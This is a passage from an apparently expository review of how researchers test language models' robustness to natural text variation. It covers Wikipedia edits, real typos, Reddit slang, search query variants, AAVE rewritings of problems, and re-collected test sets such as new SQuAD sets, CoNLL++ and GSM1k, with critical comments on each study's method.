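| AdversarialQA, BERT part | Written to defeat BERT | −12.7% | −16.5% to −5.9% |
| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic | −22.2% | −43.2% to −7.8% |

Harder questions may explain part of the difference, since almost any change to the text can alter a model's answer when its confidence is low. But if that were the only effect, the changes should correct wrong answers about as often as they spoil right ones. Nearly every model had a net loss, so something must favour the old text. One possible cause is that the question writers, who often had the old paragraph in front of them, borrowed its wording. Another is that the models were trained on the test itself, a possibility that Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

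Outdated answers are a third possible cause of the loss on DROP. Many of its answers are numbers that the reader has to work out from other numbers in the passage. If an editor corrects one of those numbers but the digits of the recorded answer still occur somewhere in the text, the program would keep the question with an answer that no longer follows. Relative changes also exaggerate losses for models that score low to begin with. The 22% loss is therefore weak evidence for Wu and colleagues' interpretation that edits damage a model's arithmetic.

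A later paper on the same theme, *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2026), reports that large models are more robust when the prompt includes examples of perturbed passages, but it describes a general remedy as still an open problem.

### Which edits cause errors

For their error analysis, Wu and colleagues compared two groups of 210 edited paragraphs from SQuAD 2.0: those where at least one encoder model went from right to wrong after the edit, and those where every encoder model stayed right. Annotators then recorded each editor's intent, such as copy editing, adding content, updating a fact, simplifying or vandalising.

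The mix of edit purposes was much the same in both groups. Copy editing, which is supposed to improve a text, occurred in more than 40% of the failures, and vandalism sometimes helped a model answer correctly. The size of the edit in bytes had little or no connection with failure.

The location of the edit did differ between successes and failures. Among answerable questions, the editor had altered the sentence containing the answer in 65.5% of the failures but only 28.5% of the successes, so the odds of such an edit were almost five times as high among the failures. Edits to that sentence are also the most likely to change the answer itself, though people could still answer 86% of the failed questions.

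An edit to a list of business figures who had studied at the University of Chicago shows how a model can start to answer wrongly while the correct answer is still in the text. The question was which chief executive of Goldman Sachs was on the list, and the answer was Jon Corzine. An editor left Corzine's entry unchanged but added nine names, including two former chief operating officers of Goldman Sachs. The editor had unintentionally added distractors like those an adversarial attacker would use, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B both switched their answers to one of these two officers.

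In about a third of the failures, the edit did not change the sentence containing the answer. Some of these failures may only reflect unstable answers, because a single error by any of the 16 models put a paragraph in the first group, while the second group required all 16 to answer correctly both times.

### Distance from the version in the training data

An edited paragraph may be harder for models trained on Wikipedia because its wording has moved away from what they learned. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested this idea in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* with eight models whose developers had published the training data. They dropped the 500-character minimum and kept every edited version of a passage, not just one.

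For each edited passage, Wu and colleagues found the text of the Wikipedia article with the same title in the model's training data. A second program turned both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 for texts that match in meaning. The passage's score was its highest similarity to any part of the article. Wu and colleagues then removed every question the model could answer without the passage, sorted the rest into ten bins by similarity and calculated the accuracy in each bin.

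Accuracy generally fell as similarity decreased. The steepest reported drop was for OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. It answered 71.1% correctly in the most similar bin (0.9 to 1.0) and 12.5% in the bin from 0.1 to 0.2. For the OLMo models, lines fitted to the bins had an average slope of 66, or 6.6 percentage points per bin. The slope was gentler on HotpotQA, at 24.

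The BoolQ figure is surprising because random guessing would get about half of the questions right. The likely reason is that the filtering removed questions the model could answer without a passage, which were 48.7% of the BoolQ items for OLMo-2-7B. The model had answered all the remaining questions wrongly without a passage, so if the passage doesn't help and the model gives the same answer again, its accuracy approaches zero. The prompt also let the model reply "unanswerable", which is never correct on BoolQ.

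Some of the edited passages may really have been no help in answering the questions. BoolQ's questions are yes-or-no, so a passage can't be checked by searching it for the answer. Wu and colleagues inspected the edited BoolQ passages but report removing only those with fewer than 56 characters. A similarity below 0.2 means the passage has hardly anything in common with the version of the article the model learned from. Ordinary copy editing would not change a paragraph that much, but vandalism or the deletion of most of the text could.

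The human test counts against this explanation. People answered questions from each bin on four of the six tests, and their accuracy did not consistently fall with similarity. But they answered the same number of questions from every bin, so the sample from each can't have been larger than the smallest bin.

The number of answers in each bin matters for the models too. A score of 12.5% could come from 1 right answer out of 8 or from 10 out of 80. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 2% to 47% in the first case and from 7% to 22% in the second. Both intervals lie well below 71.1%, so there is good reason to believe the score fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The slopes are less certain still, because a few answers at the bottom of the scale could tilt the whole line if the fit gave every bin the same weight.

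A larger problem is that similarity may not measure familiarity at all. A passage that differs a lot from the training version usually also differs a lot from the paragraph the question writer used, and it is more likely to have lost the relevant information. Unfamiliarity, distance from the question writer's paragraph and missing information would all lower accuracy, and the similarity bins cannot separate their effects. A better test would take two models trained on different snapshots of Wikipedia and give both models each snapshot's version of the same paragraph. If familiarity is the cause, each model should do better on the version from its own snapshot.

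The choice of models also limits the result. Few developers publish their training data, and the eight models here have between about 1 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small even by 2025 standards. In the published version, Wu and colleagues restrict their conclusion to fully open-source models and write only that the evolution of text "may pose" a significant challenge to them.

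### Edits that should change the answer

A model could get a perfect robustness score by ignoring small changes. To detect this, researchers need edits that change the correct output. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, had already collected such edits from Wikipedia. Their dataset, VitaminC, tests fact verification, where a model reads a claim and a sentence of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither.

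Schuster and colleagues started from about 200 million revisions. A classifier picked out about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed likely to contain a factual change, and annotators confirmed a change in 107,056 of them (35%). For each of these, writers composed a claim that the old sentence supported and the new one refuted and, where possible, a second claim that the old sentence refuted and the new one supported. For example, one edit raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the old sentence refuted the claim that more than 5 million had been sold, and the new one supported it.

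VitaminC also contains revisions that annotators made up. ALBERT-xlarge, trained on an older fact-checking dataset, FEVER, scored 96.5% on FEVER, 84.2% on the invented revisions and 58.6% on the real ones. Training on VitaminC as well raised its score on the real revisions to 88.9%. The real revisions were clearly not easy for the model trained only on FEVER, although comparing them with the invented ones is not quite fair, because only the real ones include claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes.

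The nearly 198,000 edited sentences that Schuster and colleagues' annotators read but did not pass on as factual changes could be useful too. Some were only fragments, but many must be what a natural perturbation requires, namely a real edit that a person has judged to leave the facts unchanged. Sorting edits by program is harder. The best classifier that Schuster and colleagues trained to recognise factual changes had an F1 of 83 (averaged over the factual and non-factual classes), compared with 64 for measuring only the size of the edit. It could reduce the number of candidates, but people would still have to check those that remained. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys methods for identifying why an editor made a change, as well as collections of revisions from Wikipedia and the preprint server arXiv.

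Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, selected the real revisions in VitaminC that changed a number. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged the claim correctly against both the old and new evidence. It got 91.0% of single items and 84.3% of pairs right. Most of its errors were unrelated to the edits. It returned no readable verdict in 704 of 11,887 cases, and excluding those, its accuracy on single items was 96.7%.

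The pair score proved useful when Aarnes and Setty trained the model on claims whose numbers a program had altered. Accuracy on single items fell to 78.4%, but accuracy on pairs fell much further, to 54.5%. After this training, the model tended to accept any number that was roughly right. For example, it took "$24.9 million" in the evidence as support for a claim of more than $25 million. On a test made up only of harmless edits, that tolerance could easily have looked like robustness.

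*MINTEval* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole history of an article to test how well AI systems remember information that keeps changing. It includes 196 Wikipedia histories with an average of 99 revisions each. Some questions are about the latest version and others about an earlier one, such as the text two edits before. Among six systems that used the open model Qwen3.6-35B to write the answers, the best scores were 54.2% on the latest version and 31.1% on earlier versions. Given the history directly, the model scored only 23.3% and 14.5%, but much of the text did not fit, because its input was limited to 65,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the average history has 195,000.

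## Typing errors, rephrasings and dialect: variants that people write themselves

Wikipedia's editors revise finished prose, but people who type a request to a search engine, a translation program or a chat model usually send it as it is, typos included, and nobody writes a second version. A researcher who wants matched wordings of one request therefore has to create some of them, by inserting real errors into other sentences, cleaning up messy text or paying people to write variants.

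### Real misspellings in borrowed sentences

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to test translation systems on real misspellings but had no misspelled sentences with translations. So they built tables of words and the wrong forms people had written for them. The French table covered 65,156 words and came from Wikipedia edits. The German one (1,344 words) combined Wikipedia edits with language learners' writing, and the Czech one (6,036 words) came from essays by non-native speakers. In a set of translated TED talks, they then replaced every word that appeared in the table with one of its wrong forms, chosen at random. This changed 40% to 51% of the words in the test talks.

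The usual score for translation at the time was BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale of 0 to 100. The score of Belinkov and Bisk's own French-to-English system fell from 42.5 to 17.4. Google Translate's score fell from 43.3 to 16.7, and running the text through Google's spell checker first raised it only to 21.4.

People made each of these errors, but nobody wrote the sentences that now contain them. The sentences have far too many errors. In *MTNT*, Michel and Neubig (2018) counted 4.6 spelling errors per 100 words in French Reddit comments, using a checker that seems to count proper names as errors too. Belinkov and Bisk's French talks had about nine times as many. Choosing errors at random also makes rare ones as likely as common ones, and it can put a typist's dropped letter next to a learner's confusion of two vowels.

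Some words are errors only in the sentence where they were corrected. Suppose an editor once corrected "is" to "was". The table then lists "is" as a wrong form of "was", and the program may turn "the bridge was safe" into "the bridge is safe". That is a correct sentence with a different meaning, so the recorded translation would no longer be right. Belinkov and Bisk's French source contained many corrected verb forms, so some of the measured loss may come from recorded translations that no longer match their sentences.

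Language models have greatly reduced these losses. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared them with older translation systems using COMET, a program trained to predict how people would rate a translation. On clean English-to-French text, a system trained for that language pair alone scored 87.7 and GPT-3.5 scored 88.8. Peters and Martins estimated that swapping two letters in every word would lower the first system's score by 71 points and GPT-3.5's by about 4. Those swaps are synthetic, but language models were also more robust on real social media text.

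*GitHub Typo Corpus* (Hagiwara and Mita, 2019) keeps each error in the sentence where it occurred. GitHub is a website that stores successive versions of software projects, with programmers' notes on what they changed. Hagiwara and Mita searched 43,462 fairly popular projects, all with licences that allow reuse, for changes whose note contained the word "typo". They skipped changes with more than ten edits and used a language detector to remove program code. This left 353,055 pairs of lines from before and after correction, 96% of them in English.

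Some edits labelled "typo" do not correct a typo. Fluent speakers sorted 600 of the pairs by hand, and a simple classifier trained on their decisions classified about three quarters of the English edits as true typos. About one in eight of the edits it classifies as typos changes the meaning, so people would still need to check a test set.

The bigger drawback is that a line of software documentation doesn't come with a question to answer or a translation to match. Hagiwara and Mita could test only spell checkers. On a sample of 56 spelling errors, the better of two common checkers, Aspell, corrected 64%, and 56% of its corrections were right. Anyone who wants to test a chat model on these pairs has to add a task first. Privacy is also a problem, because each record includes the identifier of the original change, which readers can use to find the people involved.

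### Messy posts and their cleaned-up versions

Michel and Neubig collected whole Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese. They used a program to find comments with at least one line to which a language model trained on clean text gave a lower probability than it gave to 99% of clean sentences. English and French comments also had to contain a word that never occurred in the clean text. Professional translators translated the comments. After removing poor translations, Michel and Neubig had about 1,000 test sentences for each of four translation directions.

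MTNT's English-to-French system scored 33.5 BLEU on news and 21.8 on Reddit comments. MTNT has no cleaned-up version of the comments, so the two scores reflect a natural distribution shift and don't compare matched pairs. Reddit comments differ from news in topic, slang and emojis as well as spelling. Further training on 36,000 translated comments raised the score to 29.7, so much of the loss probably came from unfamiliar material. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on synthetic misspellings recovered part of the loss on text like Belinkov and Bisk's but made no significant difference on MTNT, so misspellings can't have been the whole problem there.

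To build *RoCS-MT*, Bawden and Sagot (2023) searched Reddit for spellings such as "ppl" and "gr8", picked out passages with non-standard language and removed anything sexually inappropriate, insulting or likely to distress readers. Bawden then wrote a standard English counterpart for each of the 1,922 sentences, so that "btw I wud prefer them rlly quick" became "By the way, I would prefer them really quick." Professional translators worked from the standard version and received no information about the Reddit users, to protect their anonymity.

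These are matched pairs, but unusually, the messy variant came first and a researcher wrote the anchor afterwards. The sentences are also deliberately messier than average, so a drop in score shows the effect of more non-standard spelling than a typical Reddit post contains.

In 2023, GPT-4 lost between 2.1 and 3.2 COMET points on the messy versions, depending on the target language, and the worst system lost 14.6. Bawden and Sagot warned that GPT-4 may have had the posts in its training data. Two years later, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025*, tested a corrected version of the set on 56 submitted systems. This time they used two programs that rate a translation without a human translation to compare it with. A higher score is better on CometKiwi, and a lower one is better on MetricX. These are some of the results for English to Czech:

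| System | CometKiwi, cleaned | CometKiwi, original | MetricX, cleaned | MetricX, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude 4 | 79.7 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| NLLB (an older translation model) | 77.2 | 68.9 | 7.9 | 10.1 |

GPT-4.1's drop of 6.6 points on CometKiwi, compared with GPT-4's drop of 1.8 in 2023, does not show that models have become more fragile. CometKiwi rates a translation by comparing it with the source text, so a messy source can lower the rating by itself. In 2023, Bawden and Sagot rated every translation against both the messy and the cleaned source and kept the higher score, but they mention no such step for 2025.

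Some of the 2025 scores suggest that this effect is large. Three systems have exactly the same CometKiwi scores for Icelandic as for Maasai, so they evidently produced no real translation in either language. Their scores still fell by 13 points, from 35.9 on the cleaned posts to 22.7 on the originals. GPT-4.1, which did translate, lost only 5.7 points in Icelandic and 2.4 in Maasai, although Bawden and Sagot took the large drops in these two languages as a sign that models struggle more with messy text there.

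Individual translations also give reason to doubt the scores. One post begins "politics used to be moooorrreeee poollliitte". GPT-4.1 translated it into good Czech with similarly stretched vowels and got a CometKiwi score of 49.6. NLLB left most of the stretched words in English but scored 68.0, the highest of any system in the comparison. Bawden and Sagot themselves advise caution about the results.

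Comparisons between systems are somewhat safer, because the rating programs scored translations of the same posts for each system. NLLB lost more quality than the three language models on both measures, and it had also lost more than GPT-4 in 2023. This is modest evidence that large language models handle messy text better than older translation models do, but there is no trustworthy figure for how much quality they still lose.

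### Many people looking for the same thing

People word the same information need in many ways when they use a search engine. According to *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), the usual test collection has only one query for each need, so the results for most users go largely unexamined.

UQV100, a collection that Bailey and colleagues published in 2016, contains many differently worded queries for each of its topics. Crowdworkers read a short "backstory" describing why someone needed information and typed the query they would use. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) reports that the collection has 10,835 queries from 263 workers on 100 topics, with 5,744 different queries after normalisation. The workers saw no search results or relevant documents, so they could not copy wording from the right answer, as the writers of reading-test questions often could.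 Because the searches were invented, the collection doesn't reveal anyone's private interests.

Assessors have rated documents for each topic, so all the queries on a topic share the same correct output. Each topic is therefore a matched set with more than 50 variants, compared with about twenty in the video study, although no query is the natural anchor. A researcher could compute worst-of-k scores from random draws of equal size, or report how much the results vary between people's queries.

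But people with the same need don't always make the same request. Given a backstory about a sick dog, one worker might type "dog keeps vomiting" and another "vet open on Sunday", and a search engine that receives only the query can't be expected to return the same pages for both. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators* (2021), annotators compared pairs of UQV100 queries on the same topic and classified 43% of the variations as changes of meaning. Unless the pairs that differ in meaning are removed, UQV100 is better suited to measuring how well a search engine serves a range of people than how robust it is to wording. The spelling-corrected version, which averages 57.7 queries per topic, also can't be used to study typos.

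*Validating Simulations of User Query Variants* (2022) describes a smaller collection in which eight people each wrote one to ten queries for every topic in a test based on *New York Times* articles. Because each person covered every topic, differences between people can be separated from differences between topics.

Companies have records of real searches. If two queries led people to click on the same page, the queries may well express the same need. The logs of voice assistants also contain rephrasings by a single person, because someone who gets the wrong song will often ask again in other words. However, the first wording is included because it failed, and the last probably because it worked. As with adversarial examples, the failure rate in such a collection would therefore be a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary use. The person may also have changed their mind between the two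 requests. Companies have good reason not to publish their logs, because people can be identified from their requests, and even more easily from recordings of their voices.

### Edits and rewritings made to order

The most reliable way to get a variant of a test question is to ask someone to write one, but what the variant can measure depends on the instructions the writer gets. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al., 2020), experts made small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct answer. Like the factual Wikipedia edits in VitaminC, these contrast sets test whether a model's answer changes when the correct answer does, so they complement natural perturbations but can't replace them.

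In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi and colleagues (2020) used "natural perturbations" to mean edits made by people, in this case crowdworkers who slightly altered yes-or-no questions. Some of the edits changed the answer. Only those that left it unchanged would count as natural perturbations in the narrower sense, and only if one accepts edits that people were paid to make.

In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with around 33 million speakers, to rewrite 1,216 problems without changing the answers. The problems came from seven public tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning. The writers had to keep every number, condition and technical detail but make each problem sound natural to other AAVE speakers. Those who rewrote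 programming problems had a background in computer science.

A second AAVE speaker checked and edited each rewriting for naturalness, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that it kept the essential information. GPT-4o then flagged possible mistakes, a person reviewed them, and faulty rewritings went back to the writers until they passed. To protect the writers' privacy, Lin and colleagues did not require them to disclose personal information, so nobody can study in detail how a writer's background affected the wording.

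The resulting test, ReDial, has one AAVE version of each problem. Lin and colleagues ran it between September and December 2024, on models that newer ones have since replaced:

| Model | Correct in Standard English | Correct in AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (preview version) | 89.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% |
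| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8% | 27.4% |

Most of GPT-4o's 11.6-point loss comes from 240 planning questions, which ask how long a set of tasks takes if some can run at the same time. Its accuracy on these questions fell from 78.3% to 31.2%, a net loss of about 113 answers out of the 141 lost on the whole test. When Lin and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step, its accuracy on them fell only from 76.2% to 66.2%. The dialect may have made GPT-4o less likely to work through the schedule before answering, even when it interpreted the text correctly. That would fit the much smaller loss of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before it answers.

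Models generally did better on the AAVE version when asked to restate the problem in Standard English first, but they were still less accurate than on the Standard English version without this step. Restating also made the answers longer, so dialect speakers would pay more for less accurate answers.

Factors other than dialect may explain some of the drop. The Standard English problems come from well-known public tests, including four from 2021, so the models may have memorised some of them. The rewriting also changed more than grammar and vocabulary. In one problem, "encode the answer" became "wrap it up", which is less precise in any dialect. However, Lin and colleagues found that two of the larger models scored lower on AAVE than on Standard English with enough typos added to make it as hard to predict as the AAVE, so unfamiliar-looking text does not fully explain the drop.

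A better control would be to have speakers of Standard English rewrite the same problems in their own informal words. Their versions would be just as new to the models and probably about as loose in phrasing. If accuracy fell further on the AAVE versions than on these, researchers could attribute the extra loss to the dialect much more confidently.

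## New test sets made by repeating the original recipe on other text

To make ReDial, people had to rewrite and check more than a thousand problems one by one. Researchers can avoid that work if they don't need each new example to match an original one. They take text from a new source, have people write questions about it in the same way as for the original test, and compare average scores on the two tests. If only the source of the text changed, any difference in scores beyond chance must come from that change.

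### Four new versions of SQuAD

Miller and colleagues took this approach in 2020 with SQuAD, the reading test built from Wikipedia paragraphs. For one of their four new test sets, they drew 48 Wikipedia articles at random from the SQuAD team's list of 10,000, left out any already in the published data, and used the text as it stood in about June 2016, when SQuAD came out. The other three sets use *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

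They selected passages so that the lengths in characters matched SQuAD's. Newspaper paragraphs are short, so they sometimes joined consecutive ones. Crowdworkers saw the same interface and instructions as the original workers, had the same time for each task and earned the same hourly rate, adjusted for inflation. For each paragraph, one worker wrote and answered up to five questions, and at least two others also answered them. The procedure differed from the original in that the platform that had connected the original team with its workers no longer existed, and workers did at most five paragraphs at a time instead of a whole article.

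Developers who wanted a place on SQuAD's leaderboard, a public ranking of models, had to upload the model itself. Miller and colleagues could therefore run more than 100 of these models on the new questions exactly as their developers had submitted them. The researchers also answered about a thousand questions from each set themselves. The table gives the losses in points compared with the original SQuAD:

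| Source of the new test set | Questions | Models' average loss (F1) | Models' average loss (exact match) | Human loss (F1) | Slope of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 24.8 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The models' scores fell slightly on newspaper articles and much more on Reddit posts and product reviews. BERT-Large, for example, lost 2.1 F1 points on the *New York Times*, 11.5 on Reddit and 11.9 on Amazon. The human score stayed above 92 on every set.

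XLNet, the top-ranked model, was an exception. It lost nearly 10 F1 points and 40 exact-match points on the *New York Times*, although the closely related XLNet-123 had no such problem. The fault did not show up in XLNet's score on the original test, and replacing unusual punctuation characters in the articles did not fix it. Since exact match fell so much further than F1, XLNet probably still found the right place in most passages but returned a few words too many or too few.

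### What the slopes mean

The last column comes from a graph with one point for each model, which shows its F1 score on the original test and on a new one. The slope of 1.36 for Amazon means that if one model is 10 points better than another on SQuAD, it is typically 13.6 points better on the reviews. The points lie close to the lines, which account for between 89% and 99% of the variation in the new scores. A developer who chose a model by its SQuAD score would therefore usually have chosen a good one for Amazon reviews too. (When Miller and colleagues added distracting sentences to the original passages, an adversarial attack, the line accounted for only about 73%.)

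A slope above 1 also means that better models lose fewer points. It is tempting to conclude that models were becoming more robust as they improved, but that depends on how one measures the loss:

| Model | F1 on SQuAD | F1 on Amazon reviews | Loss in points | Growth of the shortfall from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (AllenNLP version) | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 1.9 times |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 2.6 times |
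| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 2.8 times |

The strongest model loses the fewest points, but its shortfall grows by the largest factor. Miller and colleagues also fitted the lines on a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range much as the logit does. The lines fit the Reddit and Amazon scores better on that scale, and all four slopes are below 1 (0.95 for Amazon). So the scores are good evidence that progress on SQuAD carried over to other text, but weak evidence that the better models were more robust in any deeper sense.

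### Why a second Wikipedia set was necessary

The new Wikipedia set serves as a control, because scores would also fall there if developers had fitted their models to the old test, or if the new crowdworkers had written harder questions or recorded answers in a slightly different style. Subtracting the 1.5 F1 points that models lost there from their losses on the other sets leaves about 2.3 points for the *New York Times*, 12.5 for Reddit and 15.9 for Amazon.

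The same subtraction shows that the choice of score matters. Exact match fell by 4.6 points on the new Wikipedia set, perhaps because the new workers disagreed with the original ones about where an answer should begin and end. It fell by only 1.2 points more on the *New York Times* set. A researcher who had collected only the newspaper set and reported only exact match might have attributed the whole drop to newspaper text, when most of it came from collecting the data again.

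People lost 3.0 points on Amazon reviews, only 0.3 more than they lost on the control, the new Wikipedia questions. This strengthens the contrast with the models, although the human scores come from a small group of researchers who had practised on SQuAD questions.

The line for the new Wikipedia set stayed straight, which suggests that developers had not overfitted their models to the old test. If they had, the newest models would have gained less and less on fresh questions, and the line would have flattened towards the top. The best models did lose somewhat more than weak ones (2.7 points for XLNet and 0.7 for BiDAF), but mild overfitting is probably not the reason, because people started from the same score as XLNet, 95.1, and also lost 2.7 points. A likelier cause is less consistent recorded answers, which lower near-perfect scores the most.

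All 7,938 questions in the control come from only 48 articles, so the sampling error of about 0.6 points that Miller and colleagues report may be too small if it treats those questions as independent. A different 48 articles might well have given a loss of zero or 3 points. Neither result would change the conclusion about Reddit and Amazon, but the remaining 2.3 points for the *New York Times* are much less certain.

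### Comparing tests that already exist

Training a model on one existing dataset and testing it on another takes less work than making a new test set. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, did this with IMDb, which has full-length film reviews by ordinary viewers, and SST-2, which has short remarks by expert film critics. If a model does worse on SST-2, the cause could be the length, the writers or how each team prepared its data. The same problem can be serious in reading tests. Miller and colleagues point out that people's F1 scores on SQuAD and on NewsQA, which is based on CNN articles, differ by 10 points. A model that scores 10 points lower on NewsQA may therefore have dropped no more than a person would.

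In their other tests, Hendrycks and colleagues avoided most of this problem by splitting a single dataset according to its own labels, such as the type of restaurant in a collection of reviews. In MNLI, one of these datasets, models judge whether one sentence follows from another. A BERT model trained on telephone conversations got 81.4% right on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. A change of source can therefore have little effect on accuracy, as with the *New York Times*.

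Their main conclusion is also fairly safe from the objection, because it compares models on the same pair of datasets, so any difference between the two sets of labels was the same for both models. They trained models to rate how similar two image captions are in meaning, then tested them on video captions. The score of an LSTM, an older type of network, fell by over 35%, while that of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT first trained on a large amount of general text, improved slightly.

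### Models that never trained on SQuAD

Nearly all the models on the leaderboard had trained on SQuAD's own questions. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared models fully trained on SQuAD with models that saw only a few solved examples in the prompt, or none. It covered more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested them on SQuAD and 15 other tests, including the four by Miller and colleagues.

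Fully trained models mostly followed a single line, whatever their architecture. Two training methods designed to improve robustness made no noticeable difference. Models given only examples in the prompt, or none, were well above the line. The best fully trained model scored more than 10 F1 points higher on SQuAD than the best model given only examples, but the two scored about the same on the other tests.

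This important result does not prove that the models without SQuAD training understand unfamiliar text better. Training on SQuAD also teaches a model the test's conventions, such as how long an answer should be. A model that hasn't learned them gets a low score on SQuAD, which can make it look more robust than it is. Shi and colleagues found the same problem with reference tests in their work on image classifiers. Learning these conventions would also explain why Awadalla and colleagues found that GPT models became less robust by this measure as the number of SQuAD training examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

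Their average also mixes the two kinds of comparison. Only four of the 15 tests follow SQuAD's recipe. The other 11 range from English exams in China to trivia questions, so in those the kind of question changes along with the text. Every model scored about as well on the new Wikipedia set as on SQuAD, as expected of a control.

Training on more varied questions can help too, though not reliably. Miller and colleagues tested models from a 2019 competition whose entrants trained on six question-answering datasets. The best of these models, Delphi, scored higher on the Reddit and Amazon test sets than any model trained on SQuAD alone, but many others were hardly more robust than the SQuAD-only models.

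### The same news agency 24 years later

A repeated recipe can also isolate the effect of time. CoNLL-2003 is the standard test of named entity recognition, in which a model marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Its test articles are Reuters news stories, almost all from 5 to 7 December 1996. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) built a new test set, CoNLL++, from Reuters stories published on the same three days of 2020, which they labelled in the CoNLL-2003 style. To check their labelling, they mixed in some of the 1996 articles and relabelled those too. Their labels matched the originals with an F1 score of 95.5.

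All the models were trained to mark names using the old training articles. An older network, BiLSTM-CRF, fell from an F1 score of 91.0 on the old test to 72.6 on the new one, while RoBERTa-Large went from 92.7 to 93.3. The gap between them therefore grew from less than two points to almost 21. Across all the models, each extra point on the old test corresponded on average to 2.7 extra points on the new one, so the old test had greatly understated the progress since 2003.

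Liu and Ritter's study investigated the cause more thoroughly than most studies of this kind. Taggers usually rely on a component first trained on general text, and in several of the weaker systems this text was old. When Liu and Ritter retrained one such component, ELMo, on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of news from about 2007 to 2011, the tagger's loss on CoNLL++ shrank from 5.3 points to 1.3. This is good evidence that the old text caused most of ELMo's loss. The evidence for RoBERTa is weaker. Adding more recent news to its training helped slightly, but RoBERTa had no loss to begin with.

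Their control is also weaker than a second Wikipedia set. They had no newly labelled articles from 1996, so they reshuffled the old dataset into new training and test portions. Most models did better on the reshuffled test, which is evidence against overfitting. But the reshuffling probably made the test easier, because stories from the same few days could now appear in both portions.

The same agency published different kinds of text in the same week of December in 1996 and 2020. The 1996 test contains 5,648 names and the 2020 test only 4,007 in almost the same number of words, mainly because nearly a third of the 1996 articles are tables of sports results or betting odds. Liu and Ritter found that removing the tables hardly changed the scores.

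### New school problems to detect memorisation

Researchers can test whether models have memorised the old questions by repeating the recipe with text from the same source. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people about $180,000 to write and check new problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three old problems and wrote a new one with the same number of steps. A second person then solved it without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check, and 1,205 went into the final test, GSM1k.

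Zhang and colleagues checked how similar the two tests were, using methods other collectors could copy. They showed people four old problems and one new one and rewarded them for finding the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a separate trial, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new ones were probably no harder.

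Some models clearly did worse on the new problems. The small model Yi-6B-Chat lost the most, falling 8.0 points from 43.7% to 35.7%. The strongest models lost almost nothing. GPT-4o went from 93.1% to 92.9%, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 80.2% to 82.4%. Models that were more likely to produce the text of the old problems tended to lose more, though the correlation was modest (0.36). Memorisation therefore explains some of the losses, but developers may also have trained their models on similar problems or chosen the version that scored best on GSM8k.

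A single model's loss on the new test can depend heavily on the prompt. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model got 18.7% on the old test and 21.7% on the new one, a gain of 3 points. With a different prompt it got 76.0% and 69.6%, a loss of more than 6 points. The first pair of scores probably reflects the format of the model's answers more than its arithmetic. The pattern for whole families of models was steadier, and a loss that appears with both prompts is much better evidence than a loss that appears with only one.

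### Choosing the hardest shifts

A third approach selects existing datasets by rule. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier researchers often chose shifted test sets by popularity and ended up with training and test sets that were too similar. Their collection, BOSS, covers five tasks with 20 datasets. For each task, the training set must be large and varied, and the three shifted test sets must come from different sources and differ substantially in meaning from the training set. If several candidates remain, they prefer the one on which a trained model does worst.

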